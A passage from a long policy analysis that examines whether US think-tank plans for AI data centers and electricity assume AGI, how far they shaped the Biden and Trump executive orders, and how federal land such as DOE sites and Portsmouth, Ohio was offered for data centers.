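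Fist's short version, on rebuilding.tech, comes closer to the claim but makes it conditional. He argues that building the most advanced models in America would let the country withhold them from its adversaries, an option it may need "in worlds where the predictions of those at the frontier" are right. The predictions he lists are huge AI workforces that dominate cyberspace, mass persuasion, elaborate espionage and much faster weapons design. Fist doesn't say how likely he thinks they are, and his argument doesn't require it, because such an option can be worth paying for even at fairly modest odds.

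Fist used the same construction soon after Part III came out, in an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology and China. The other guests were Datta and Ben Della Rocca, who had helped write Biden's order. In the interview, titled *Energy*, Fist said American companies were building models that "they believe could, within just a few years," reshape the balance of economic and military power. His examples were AI systems that carry out massive cyberattacks on their own, automate scientific research or replace remote workers. "If this is true," he said, the models need protection from theft.

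The last two examples come close to AGI as most people define it. If the Institute for Progress had stated that sentence in Part III as its own view, the plan would belong in class (b) without much argument. But Fist was reporting what the companies believed and working out what would follow.

The one forecast Fist made in his own name was that, over the next few years, the leading American developers would use their most powerful models internally before releasing them, partly because a new model could speed up a developer's own research. He thought such models would probably be stolen eventually, but that even a delay would help the United States keep its lead by giving American companies time to use them for AI research and cyber defense. He admitted that there was "some hand-waving in this theory of victory". Still, he would have had little reason to plan this way if he expected AI to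 remain a useful office tool.

Datta mentioned AGI once, while explaining why climate pledges would not hold back the AI companies. He said that a company would even start up a coal plant "if they know they can get AGI first". He was describing what companies want, and gave no opinion on whether or when they would get it.

Schneider made the most explicit claims about AGI. He introduced the series as a study of how to make sure that AGI "is invented in the USA", predicted that AGI would exist within four years, and later objected that geothermal power might be too slow because "AGI's coming soon". Fist replied with an order of construction: gas plants first, solar power and batteries wherever possible, geothermal alongside them, small reactors somewhat later and fusion perhaps in 20 years. He neither accepted nor disputed that AGI was coming soon. Schneider's description of the series should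 not be attributed to its writers.

The plan's wording puts it in (c), but its two halves depend on powerful AI to different degrees. The energy half only requires that there be customers for a lot of electricity. The security half depends more on powerful AI, because protecting a data center against the best foreign intelligence services is expensive and an ordinary commercial product would rarely justify the expense. Someone who considers the security requirements the most important part of the plan could reasonably put it in (b).

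In the short version, Fist writes that "given enough time, market forces will solve many of these issues," but that government has to help "to hit aggressive timelines". The reason for federal action is therefore the need for speed. The five-year deadline comes from the companies' plans and from the risk that other countries will build the clusters first. This reasoning is coherent without AGI, but weaker, because a country that loses an ordinary industry for a few years can often win some of it back with subsidies or better products, while losing the lead in AGI for a few years might be permanent.

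### Forecasts that need much less than AGI

*The AI Power Surge* is more open about the uncertainty of AI's future than the other documents, and models three scenarios. In the first, the investment boom that followed ChatGPT lasts eight years or more, as it might if AI changed production as much as electricity, cheap steel and the combustion engine did between 1870 and 1914. In the second, it lasts five years, as with the personal computer, which transformed office work but left most of the economy largely unchanged. In the third, modeled on the dot-com boom, it ends after two years. The forecast of 84 GW comes from the first scenario.

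CSIS notes that the leading AI developers are raising hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect a transformation on the scale of the first scenario. The paper doesn't endorse that expectation, and includes the other two scenarios because markets have been wrong before. The forecast therefore belongs in (c). Its highest figure describes a world in which AI transforms the economy, but the model case for that world took more than forty years, which is far from a short timeline.

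The paper also estimates how useful AI would have to be to pay for the build-out. In the top scenario, interest and depreciation on data centers reach $430 billion a year in 2030. American software engineers should by then earn more than $1 trillion a year in total, so AI would cover the cost if it made the average engineer 42 percent more productive. Alternatively, a fifth of people in rich countries could cover it by paying about $160 a month for AI entertainment, which would have to be about as appealing as cable television.

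One step is too generous. CSIS treats the 42 percent gain as equivalent to hiring 40 percent fewer engineers for the same output, but an engineer who does 1.42 times as much work replaces only 1.42 engineers, which cuts the number needed by about 30 percent. To save $430 billion in wages, companies would need a gain of about 75 percent:

1 − 1 / 1.75 ≈ 0.43

The estimate also leaves out the cost of electricity. Even so, a tool that nearly doubles the output of one profession is far less capable than a machine that can do most intellectual work. A planner could accept the largest of the CSIS forecasts, and the federal measures to meet it, without having a view on AGI.

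The arguments in the class (d) documents depend even less on when AGI arrives. McGeady and colleagues start from data center projects already under development, more than 80 GW of which could come online in the United States by 2030, and add demand from chip factories, battery plants and electric heating. The Atlantic Council concedes that more efficient chips and models might reduce AI's electricity use, but still expects the country to need a lot of new power, partly because ordinary cloud computing is growing too. FDD also favors DOE land because data centers there would not compete with communities struggling with other priorities such as affordable housing.

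The memo from the Foundation for American Innovation stays in (d), though one phrase might hint at concern about very powerful AI. The memo warns that if large data centers move offshore, the United States will lose "leverage over compute governance". Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling the chips and data centers it requires. Many people who worry about very powerful AI favor this approach, but so do officials who simply want to keep advanced chips from China's army. The rest of the summary is about competitiveness, security and the spread of useful applications.

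Expectations about AGI can still affect these forecasts indirectly. The Institute for Progress based the size of its cluster partly on the companies' plans, and CSIS checked its growth rates against planned projects and chief executives' public statements. If some of those executives were ordering data centers because they expected AGI, the demand that the think tanks measured partly reflects that belief. The think tanks could report the demand accurately without sharing the belief, but their forecasts would probably fall if the companies stopped expecting AGI.

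### Two texts that argue from AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, the same month the Institute for Progress began its series. He wrote it independently of any think tank, but it covers much of the same ground as the blueprints. He wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible", and by AGI he meant models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected hundreds of millions of these systems to automate AI research and produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, by about the end of the decade.

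One chapter follows the same trend in training clusters that Fist and Datta used. Aschenbrenner's table multiplies the size of the largest cluster by ten every two years:

| Year | Chips, in H100 equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 MW |
| 2024 | about 100,000 | billions of dollars | about 100 MW |
| 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW |
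| 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW |
| 2030 | about 100 million | more than $1 trillion | about 100 GW |

The 2026 row closely matches that year's gigawatt sites. The next row looks doubtful because no campus Epoch AI lists comes near 10 GW, although a cluster could combine several.

Aschenbrenner assumes tenfold growth every two years, or about 3.2x a year, compared with 2.6x in the central forecast from EPRI and Epoch AI. His 2030 cluster would draw 20 times as much power as the one in the Institute for Progress plan and use more than a fifth of current American electricity production. In his table, product revenue pays for the early clusters. The last would require someone to spend over a trillion dollars on a single cluster, which is much more plausible if investors and governments think that AGI is at stake.

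Most of Aschenbrenner's remedies would fit easily into a think-tank report. He wanted the clusters in the United States, partly because a foreign government could seize them or steal the models. He thought natural gas could power them quickly, and he blamed climate commitments, utility regulation and NEPA reviews for the delay. His belief in AGI affected how much power he asked for and how much he would sacrifice to get it, more than the kind of federal help he wanted. He went further than the blueprints in predicting that the government would take charge of AGI development in a national project by 2027 or 2028.

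Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in the Commission's November 2024 annual report was that Congress establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission defined AGI more strictly than most authors do, as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

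The recommendation asks Congress to give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and asks the Secretary of Defense to give the whole AI supply chain a "DX" rating. DX is the highest priority in the Defense Production Act's rating system, and suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. The Institute for Progress later proposed priority orders under the same law for turbines and transformers. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that energy was a serious bottleneck for training large models and suggested faster permits for data centers.

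The Commission's recommendation would be hard to place in the four classes because it treats AGI as something to win but doesn't forecast when anyone will win it. Most of the think tanks' proposals would still have a purpose without AGI, but the Commission's program explicitly depends on it.

### Why the plans leave AGI out

Five of the fourteen documents are public comments to agencies that were consulting on a particular subject, which partly explains the lack of predictions about AGI. RAND's comment to the DOE, for example, had headings for interest in a solicitation, on-site power generation, power from elsewhere, and obstacles. People answering questions on such topics have little reason to predict AGI, so the lack of predictions in these five comments is very weak evidence about what their writers believed.

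The longer reports may not have needed to assume that AGI would arrive soon. The 5 GW calculation works without that premise, and so does the CSIS forecast. The reports' planning periods also suggest that their authors weren't counting on AGI in two or three years. McGeady and colleagues worry about replacing coal plants that will retire in the mid-2030s, and they expect new reactor designs to contribute significantly only by then. The Institute for Progress warns that a gas plant may take around 20 years to pay for itself and could lose its customer long before that, because the chips it powers last about four years. An energy economist would naturally worry about this, but someone convinced that AGI would arrive in 2027 would be unlikely to delay a gas plant over it.

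Some authors may instead have expected AGI and left it out to persuade a wider audience. This seems most likely of the Institute for Progress. Part III calls on a new Republican administration to act, and its proposals could appeal to climate advocates, gas companies, the nuclear industry and people worried about China. A forecast of AGI could have put off any of these groups. Fist also spoke more freely on ChinaTalk than he and Datta had in writing.

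But the interview is weaker support for this reading than it first seems. Schneider shared the AGI premise and offered it to his guests more than once, so they had little to lose by agreeing, yet Fist still attributed the strongest claims to the companies. "AGI" wasn't a taboo word in Washington either, since an official commission had put it at the top of its recommendations a few months before Part III. Neither Fist nor Datta has publicly said they removed a forecast from the plan, and the plan is small for people who secretly agreed with Aschenbrenner. They asked for 5 GW clusters by 2030, while he expected 100 GW.

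The first reading is probably right for CSIS, the Bipartisan Policy Center and the Atlantic Council. They came to AI through their work on the electricity system, and the electricity demand they saw was reason enough to write.

In their Institute for Progress proposal, Fist and Datta seem to have thought the companies might be right about AGI arriving in the next few years, but wanted a plan worth carrying out even if the companies were wrong. Their demand for security against the world's best intelligence services would be difficult to explain if they had given AGI no weight. They also spent many pages on financing geothermal wells and small reactors, most of which would come too late, and they would have been unlikely to do that if they were sure AGI was coming so soon.

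## Evidence that the proposals influenced the orders

Biden and Trump both ordered measures that think tanks had recommended, including data centers on federal land and new exclusions from NEPA review. There is little evidence that either president acted because of those recommendations. The evidence is weakest for Biden's order, because its lead drafter explained it without crediting an outside paper. It is somewhat stronger for Trump's AI Action Plan, because its main drafter had worked at a think tank, though mostly on other subjects.

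### What would count as evidence

A fact supports a claim of influence only if it would have been less likely without the influence. The quantity that matters is a ratio:

P(fact | the paper influenced the order) ÷ P(fact | it did not)

If the ratio is close to 1, the fact is almost worthless as evidence, however suggestive it looks.

Publication dates are most useful for ruling papers out. Drafters can't have used a paper published after their order, although they might have heard its ideas from the authors. An earlier date is little evidence of influence, because many papers on a popular subject will have come out before any given order.

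Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence when the wording is unusual, because it is less likely to have been chosen independently. An invented term such as "Special Compute Zone" appearing in both a paper and an order would be strong evidence, while a shared call for faster permits is very weak evidence.

The officials who drafted the orders know best what they read, but they may forget it or prefer to credit their own office. Think tanks tend to overstate their influence, because funders like to see results. Testimony is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a former official credits an outsider with a popular policy.

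A formal comment or a recorded meeting proves that a proposal reached the government, but not that anyone acted on it. Someone who moves from a think tank into government can bring its ideas along, but presidents hire people who already agree with them, so the appointment and the policy may both follow from what the president wanted anyway.

### Biden's order

The full Special Compute Zones paper came out too late to have influenced EO 14141. Datta's talk on the Institute for Progress proposal for FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, was also too late, on 31 May 2025. The remaining possible influences are Part II of *Compute in America* and the Foundation for American Innovation's memo on federal lands.

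The memo came out four weeks before Biden signed the order, with the holidays in between. The order fills 21 pages of the Federal Register and assigns tasks to half a dozen departments, so its drafters had very probably decided to use federal land before the memo was published. They could still have taken a detail from it.

Part II had more time to influence the order, and the best evidence on whether it did comes from Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House's work on AI infrastructure at the National Security Council and developed the order. He told ChinaTalk that the compute behind frontier models was growing 4–5x a year, "based on publicly available statistics". He said the leading training runs would need gigawatts of electricity within a few years, even after allowing for more efficient chips.

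Fist and Datta had made essentially the same argument in Part II. But anyone could have made it from public data on training runs, and Della Rocca's range isn't evidence of borrowing from Fist and Datta's single estimate of 5x.

He did mention a source for one part of the order. The Department of Energy has legal powers to build power lines jointly with private developers, and he said a department analysis published under President Obama had found that these powers might sometimes let a project avoid lengthy state approvals. Otherwise he described staff work, including reading about environmental permitting law and watching law school lectures on the Clean Air Act.

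Della Rocca did not credit any think tank when he explained the order, although Fist and Datta were guests on the same program and the host had praised their series. He could easily have mentioned their work, so the omission is evidence against influence. The evidence is weak because the conversation was about the policies rather than their origins.

Fist and Datta didn't claim credit for Biden's order either. At the start of Part III, the Institute for Progress writes that "parts of this agenda have already begun" and that the order took many of the basic steps. An institute that aims for counterfactual impact would normally be glad to say more, but Part III was an appeal to the Trump administration, which might not have welcomed a plan that had shaped one of Biden's last orders.

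The order, as printed in the Federal Register, mainly cites the government's own work: a national security memorandum on AI from October 2024, targets for nuclear power from November 2024, a Department of Energy report on grid technology and a Bureau of Land Management study of solar sites. It also mentions a White House task force on AI data centers, which it dates to 29 October 2024. The White House therefore had people working on the problem in the same month that Part II came out.

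The order also never mentions 5 GW, the most recognizable number in Part II. Its only figure in gigawatts is in a preference for sites near transmission lines with at least 1 GW of spare capacity. It defines a frontier AI data center as one that can train a model that roughly matches the best models of its time in performance or training compute, regardless of how much power that takes.

Much of the rest of the order appears to extend the Biden administration's existing policies to AI data centers. Developers had to match their electricity use with new clean power hour by hour. The departments were to favor bidders with high labor standards and choose at least one consortium of smaller firms if a qualified one applied. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) promised to speed the clean energy transition without new costs for American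 families. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) cited competitive advantage and national security as well as clean energy. The administration could have adopted these provisions without a think-tank blueprint, and Fist and Datta objected to the clean power rule.

The Biden White House had also hired from a think tank, but years earlier and from one that wrote none of the blueprints. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Jason Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan to help craft AI policy. Buchanan came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded, under a law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. The hire gave the White House its own AI expert, which if anything made it less dependent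 on outside papers.

### Trump's order and the Action Plan

By July 2025 all the main proposals were public, and Datta had given his talk 53 days before Trump signed EO 14318. The proposals therefore came early enough to influence the order, but the dates don't show that they did. A better test is to compare what the think tanks asked for with what Trump would probably have done without them.

Fist and Datta had asked Trump for a new order to fix three problems with Biden's: the clean power rule, the lack of strong tools against permit delays and equipment shortages, and security requirements that they considered too weak. Trump's new order dropped the clean power rule, but he needed no persuading on that point. Months earlier, in the ChinaTalk interview, Jordan Schneider had said that the renewable regulations "will obviously disappear in the next few weeks".

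Trump's order does not use the Defense Production Act to put data centers first in line for turbines, or demand strong security in return for federal help. He would have needed more persuading to take either step. The think tanks' recommendations were more likely to be adopted when they matched what he already wanted, as one would expect if they had little influence.

The closest match in wording concerns categorical exclusions. Fist's short version on rebuilding.tech recommends new ones and notes that a 2023 law also lets agencies adopt each other's. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to pursue both measures, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes them too. But Biden's order contained the same pair in January, before Part III came out, so the match is weak evidence of influence. The simplest explanation is that all of these documents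 drew on the 2023 law.

A second match is on the first page of the Plan, which quotes Trump as saying that breakthroughs in AI and other fields "have the potential to reshape the global balance of power". Fist uses nearly the same words in his short version on rebuilding.tech, where he writes of AI systems that could "reshape the global balance of economic and military power". But the quotation is undated, and the phrase is common. When the Plan came out, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also spoke of AI altering the global balance of power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

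At least one institute, RAND, gave the administration its energy proposals in a public comment about four months before it published the Plan. RAND, CNAS and FDD sent comments to the Department of Energy, but these went to officials who were choosing sites, and the people drafting the order may never have seen them.

### The man who held the pen

CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists Sacks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), as the Action Plan's authors. Dean Ball, an OSTP adviser, did most of the drafting, and the National Cryptologic Foundation calls him the "primary staff drafter". Ball had begun his career as a writer at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. In August 2025 he left the government for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which published the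 memo on federal lands. MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI* describes the move as a return.

In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball says that he "personally held the pen" for most of the process. Every agency sent in changes, and when they conflicted, the person holding the pen chose between them.

That makes Ball the most likely person to have carried think-tank ideas into the Trump White House, but there are reasons to doubt that he carried these ones. The government had 180 days to produce the Plan, and about 80 of them had passed when he arrived in mid-April. In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he says his research background was largely in state and local policy and describes his knowledge of the federal government as intermediate. The Plan's permit section covers FAST-41, a federal process for coordinating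 permits on large projects, and nationwide permits under the Clean Water Act. An expert in state policy is unlikely to have thought of these ideas himself, so they probably came from agency staff or outsiders.

Ball's description of the work gives some reason to think outsiders could have helped. He sometimes had only 20 minutes or an hour to think through a very complicated question, and he advises anyone considering such a job to arrive with well-developed ideas. With so little time, a finished proposal that already cites the right statute is very useful. But Ball heard from an enormous number of people, including high school classmates he hadn't spoken to in almost 20 years, so any single think tank had to compete with many others for his attention.

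It is also unclear how much of this applies to EO 14318, because Ball's accounts of drafting concern the Plan, which is a separate document. But he says that after Rubio reorganized the National Security Council in late May, anything "vaguely AI-related" came to him by default. As an example, he describes circulating a draft executive order to the agencies that would have to carry it out. He doesn't say which order, but Trump signed EO 14318 about two months after the reorganization.

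Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a policy team, according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*. He took the job a year after the Plan came out, so it is poor evidence of what went into the Plan, though it will interest people who suspect that AI companies were behind the government's policy.

### Other explanations

The companies had a motive to influence the order and access to officials. In September 2024, a month before Part II, Sam Altman and other technology executives met officials at the White House. OpenAI then gave the government a document arguing for 5 GW data centers in several states, Bloomberg reported at the time. Della Rocca also told ChinaTalk that the order was meant to allow gigawatt-scale construction on the timelines that "leading developers will ultimately need". The companies therefore probably contributed more to the urgency of Biden's order than any think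 tank did. Fist and Datta had also taken their 5 GW figure largely from company plans, and a common source would make the papers and the order look alike even if no official had read the papers.

Industry welcomed Trump's policies, but that does not show that the proposals influenced them. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, reproduces praise for the Plan from the chip designer Arm, the software company Box and the Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives that singled out permitting reform. Businesses often praise policies they never asked for, so this praise is weak evidence of lobbying.

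Agency staff could easily have reached the same ideas on their own, because a president who wants data centers quickly and doesn't want to wait for Congress has few tools. He can lease federal land, speed up federal permits and lend money from existing programs. Trump's order relies heavily on existing law. Besides the military leasing law, it uses a 2015 transportation law to coordinate permits and the 2023 changes to NEPA to let agencies borrow each other's exclusions.

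Permitting reform also began long before anyone connected it with AI. Datta told ChinaTalk that Congress created a categorical exclusion for some energy production in 2005, which he counted among the causes of the shale oil and gas boom. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, before Part III came out, and created a National Energy Dominance Council in February 2025. In the Plan, the White House lists the council among its achievements on permits, along with rewriting NEPA rules across the agencies. In his first major speech as director of OSTP, Kratsios called regulation "the greatest obstacle to limitless energy in this country", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

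This older agenda is probably the main source of what Trump ordered on permits. The most likely source of what he ordered on federal land is Biden's order, which he revoked. Biden had told the Departments of Defense and Energy to find sites by the end of February 2025 and the Department of the Interior to find land for clean power, and Trump's order gives all three departments a role in offering land. If Part II or the December memo influenced Biden's order, they could have indirectly influenced Trump's, even if no one in his White House had read them.

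### AGI in the orders and in officials' remarks

Neither order mentions AGI, and neither does the Action Plan.

| Document | Terms for very capable AI | Dates for construction |
|---|---|---|
| EO 14141 | "frontier AI", "powerful future systems" | Data centers at full capacity by the end of 2027; nuclear power for data centers by the end of 2035 |
| EO 14318 | None; it defines a data center project by its load of more than 100 MW | None |
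| AI Action Plan | "frontier AI systems", "the most powerful AI systems" | None |

Biden's order comes closest to discussing AGI. It requires the government to evaluate and manage risks from "the powerful capabilities that future frontier AI may possess", and it requires companies on federal sites to work with the government on testing their models. Della Rocca attributed the 2027 deadline to the growth of training runs, "assuming current trends continue", rather than to a forecast of AGI. The order also asks for a list of sites where reactors could be supplying data centers by 2035, which shows that its drafters were planning for the long run as well.

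Yet at least one senior official in that White House did expect AGI soon. Buchanan had been its special adviser on AI. In March 2025, less than two months after the administration left office, he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that extraordinarily capable AI systems were coming in the next couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He didn't love the term AGI but thought it would fit. The term's absence is therefore weak evidence about what officials believed. But the interview doesn't show that Buchanan's forecast led to the order, because Della Rocca's argument from compute doesn't depend on that forecast.

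The Trump administration described AI as a very important but fairly ordinary technology. In the Plan, the White House promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but it compares AI's need for infrastructure with that of earlier general-purpose technologies. It expects AI to improve workers' lives by complementing their work, "not replacing it", which suggests it did not expect machines to do most intellectual work within a few years. It also says that the main bottleneck is often slow adoption by large organizations rather than the supply of better models. But the White House did expect models to keep improving, since it warns later in the Plan that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and weapons development.

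Sacks argued for the Plan on grounds of economic and military power. In August 2025, a few weeks after Trump signed the order, he addressed AGI more directly, writing on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were performing about equally well and that no company was pulling ahead by having its AI improve itself.

Buchanan and Sacks disagreed about AGI, but the administrations they advised both opened federal land to data centers and tried to speed up permits, so officials didn't need to share a timeline to choose the same measures. Views about AGI may have mattered more for security. Biden's order required companies on federal sites to meet security standards and cooperate on testing, and Trump's replacement order dropped those conditions. But Trump's dislike of regulation would explain that just as well.

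## Federal land and special compute zones

The Institute for Progress wanted the government to create Special Compute Zones, but neither Biden nor Trump did. Both took the smaller step of offering to lease federal land to data center developers. By late 2026, one planned project was as large as a proposed zone. Its site was a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, and the land around it. The builders had cleared some ground but laid no foundations, and much of the campus may end up on private farmland.

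### What a zone would be

Fist and Datta of the Institute for Progress proposed Special Compute Zones, where developers would get faster permits and help financing power plants in return for accepting stricter security. Each training cluster would draw at least 5 GW, and Fist and Datta hoped the zones would eventually hold tens to hundreds of gigawatts.

The think tanks looked for places where construction could start soon. Local governments have little control over federal land. Nuclear plants and soon-to-retire coal plants already have transmission lines and other heavy equipment. Parts of the West have promising geothermal resources, many of them under land that the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management can readily lease.

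The 5 GW minimum is hard to meet. Fist and Datta counted 74 coal plants, with a combined capacity of 35 GW, that were due to retire by the end of 2029. They average under 500 MW, so a typical coal site could supply about a tenth of a zone's power. Its grid connection would still be valuable, but the developer would have to get the rest of the power from other sources.

The government would start by reviewing its own land. The Departments of Energy, Interior and Defense and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, would each list parcels that are underused or could hold a data center. The review would also cover old power plants and transmission lines, including private ones, that federal loans could help modernize. It would mark land disturbed by earlier construction, because some projects there qualify for categorical exclusions from NEPA.

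Fist and Datta also wanted officials to study whether the government could acquire more land. The Atomic Energy Act allows DOE to buy, lease or condemn property, but only for the act's purposes, which mostly concern nuclear materials and facilities. A data center with its own reactor might qualify, but one that runs on gas probably would not.

Their model for reusing federal land was Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons and became the country's most contaminated nuclear site. DOE leases part of it to Energy Northwest, which runs a nuclear power plant there. Amazon has been working with Energy Northwest on small reactors, reportedly nearby. Such land has few competing uses and often has power lines left from its old industry.

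The institute also wanted one official, an "AI data center czar", to run the whole effort. The czar would need experience in the executive branch, energy infrastructure and private business, and would coordinate the land search, permits, federal loans and security work. The case for a czar is that one department may control the land, another the wetlands permit and a third the loan, while nobody is responsible for finishing the cluster. Trump had already named Sacks his AI and crypto czar when Part III came out, so Fist and Datta were probably asking for a narrower job, more focused on construction. A czar could press the departments to hurry, but the secretaries would keep the power Congress gave them to sign leases.

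### Local permits and federal review

A county can usually stop a data center on private land by refusing to rezone the site, but it generally has no such power over federal property. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommended leasing land from the Departments of Defense and Energy because this would avoid state and local zoning. It suggested sites close to Bureau of Land Management land, which could hold the power plants.

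Developers on federal land still need some state and local permits. Congress requires federal facilities to follow state and local air pollution rules, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. Biden's order accordingly told the Environmental Protection Agency to help state and local officials with air permits for the chosen sites. Power lines and pipelines also have to cross land outside the site, where the usual approvals apply.

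The Institute for Progress points out that energy development on federal land automatically triggers a NEPA review. A private project with no federal money or permits generally doesn't need one. Moving to federal land therefore replaces a county's decision with a federal review, which saves time only if the agency is quicker than the county. The NEPA requirement was one reason Fist and Datta found Biden's offer of land inadequate.

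New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, the three sites with about a gigawatt each in late 2026, are all on private land, so the best private sites evidently did not need federal land. But these sites all got local approval, so they provide little evidence of how many others failed to get it.

### Competitive leasing

The Foundation for American Innovation focused on how to lease federal land well. Its memo recommends public-private partnerships with competitive leases and performance incentives. In a competitive lease, the agency announces a site and terms, companies submit proposals, and the agency picks the one that best serves its goals. A performance incentive might lower the rent for a company that finishes on time.

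The foundation argued that agencies could do this with existing legal powers and experience from renewable energy projects on public land. It wanted sites with reliable power, good fiber-optic connections, efficient cooling and little exposure to natural hazards. Developers would also need to find workers and fit in with surrounding communities.

Leasing works for a project of any size and doesn't require a czar. Competition gives the government a choice of developers and some protection against leasing land too cheaply. But a lease supplies only land, and a company that wins a site without enough transmission still has to wait for more. The institute's plan better addressed the power shortage, but the foundation's was much easier to carry out, and both presidents' policies ended up closer to it.

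### Siting rules in the two orders

EO 14141 allowed less than a year between its signing and the start of construction. The Departments of Defense and Energy each had 45 days to identify at least three sites, "if possible", and then had to determine whether they could legally lease them. They were to open a public competition by the end of March 2025, close it within 30 days and announce winners by the end of June. Agencies would aim to issue every construction permit by the end of the year.

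Several of the order's siting preferences would make those permits easier to get. A site away from streams and wetlands may not need a permit under the Clean Water Act, and clean local air makes an air permit simpler to get. The order also favored suitable terrain, nearby transmission lines and communities that wanted a data center.

Winners would pay the market rent and cover the cost of environmental reviews, any new transmission, and eventually taking the buildings down. They would accept security and testing terms and plan to offer spare computing power to startups. They would also buy a share of their advanced chips from American factories, or work toward being able to.

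The Department of the Interior was to find land for clean power and, by mid-March, designate at least five Priority Geothermal Zones. These were the only zones in either order, and they were for power plants.

Trump's order directs the Departments of the Interior and Energy to offer "appropriate authorizations" for sites they identify, after talking to industry and consulting the Department of Commerce about which companies should get them. The Secretary of Defense is to lease land on bases competitively when he considers it "necessary or desirable". The Environmental Protection Agency is to look for polluted industrial land that data centers could reuse, and write guidance on it within 180 days.

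| | EO 14141, January 2025 | EO 14318, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest project | No size; able to train a leading model | More than 100 MW, or $500 million of investment, or chosen on other grounds |
| Number of sites | At least three each from Defense and Energy by 28 February 2025 | No number or date |
| Choice of developer | Competition by 31 March, winners by 30 June 2025 | Competition required only on military land |
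| Start of construction | 1 January 2026 | No date |
| Full operation | 31 December 2027 | No date |
| Power supply | New clean power, matched hour by hour | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other steady sources |
| Geothermal zones | At least five by 15 March 2025 | None |

Trump kept Biden's policy of leasing federal land, including the competitive leasing of military land, but dropped the schedule, the geothermal zones and the detailed conditions on lessees. Neither president adopted the 5 GW minimum, and Trump's order sets a threshold of 100 MW. Fist and Datta wanted a data center czar to overcome the division of work among agencies, but neither order created one. Trump's order divides the work among the Departments of Commerce, Energy, Interior and Defense and several smaller offices.

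Trump's order cites the same section of the Atomic Energy Act that the institute had suggested using to acquire land. But the order uses it to support authorizations on sites the government already has, and DOE's lawyers would have known the section anyway.

### The Energy Department's sites

DOE came close to conducting the land review, at least for its own property. On 3 April 2025, about five weeks after the date in Biden's order, it named 16 possible sites, including Los Alamos, Idaho National Laboratory and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025) traces the idea to that order. Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan Project". The department kept Biden's target of starting operations by the end of 2027.

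Biden's schedule called for bids by then, but the Department of Energy was only asking for information. In its *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information*, it asked companies about technology, costs and ways of running the sites. According to Data Center Dynamics' *US DOE identifies 16 sites on federal land*, the department gave an exact location and details of grid and water capacity for some sites, but only a general description for others. Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, had 110 acres that could hold a 1,000 MW data center, which might start operating by 2028.

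At Argonne's density, 5 GW of data centers would fit on about 550 acres, not counting most of the land needed for power plants. DOE's Idaho office had identified roughly 44,000 acres. The government has far more land than data centers could use, but sites with power available soon are scarce.

In July 2025 the department narrowed the list to four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (EnergyTech, *DOE's FYI to Bolster AI*). Idaho invited proposals first, by September 2025. Developers would get long-term leases and pay for everything themselves, according to the American Public Power Association. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, noted that the department would favor projects that included new nuclear power. This preference conflicts with a 2027 target because reactors take too long to build.

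In July 2026, a year after the four sites were selected, developers announced a $100 billion data center campus on DOE land at Paducah (Tamborrino, 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*). Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, is behind the project. Amentum, an engineering contractor, was negotiating a lease for a 2 GW project at Savannah River. The department rejected the proposals it had received for Oak Ridge.

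In October 2025 the Air Force also invited proposals to lease land for up to 50 years at five bases, in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. It expected to choose applicants in January 2026. Each project had to cost at least $500 million and draw at least 100 MW, according to Inside Defense's *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*. Trump's order uses the same thresholds but requires a project to meet only one of them. The land was for commercial data centers, though the Air Force might buy services from them. A project could meet all of the Air Force's terms and still be far too small for a special compute zone.

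### Portsmouth, Ohio

The biggest project is planned for Portsmouth, which was among the 16 sites in April 2025 but not among the four that DOE chose in July. The Trump administration announced the data center in mid-February 2026 as part of a trade deal with Japan, according to *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026). The developer, SB Energy, belongs to the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank.

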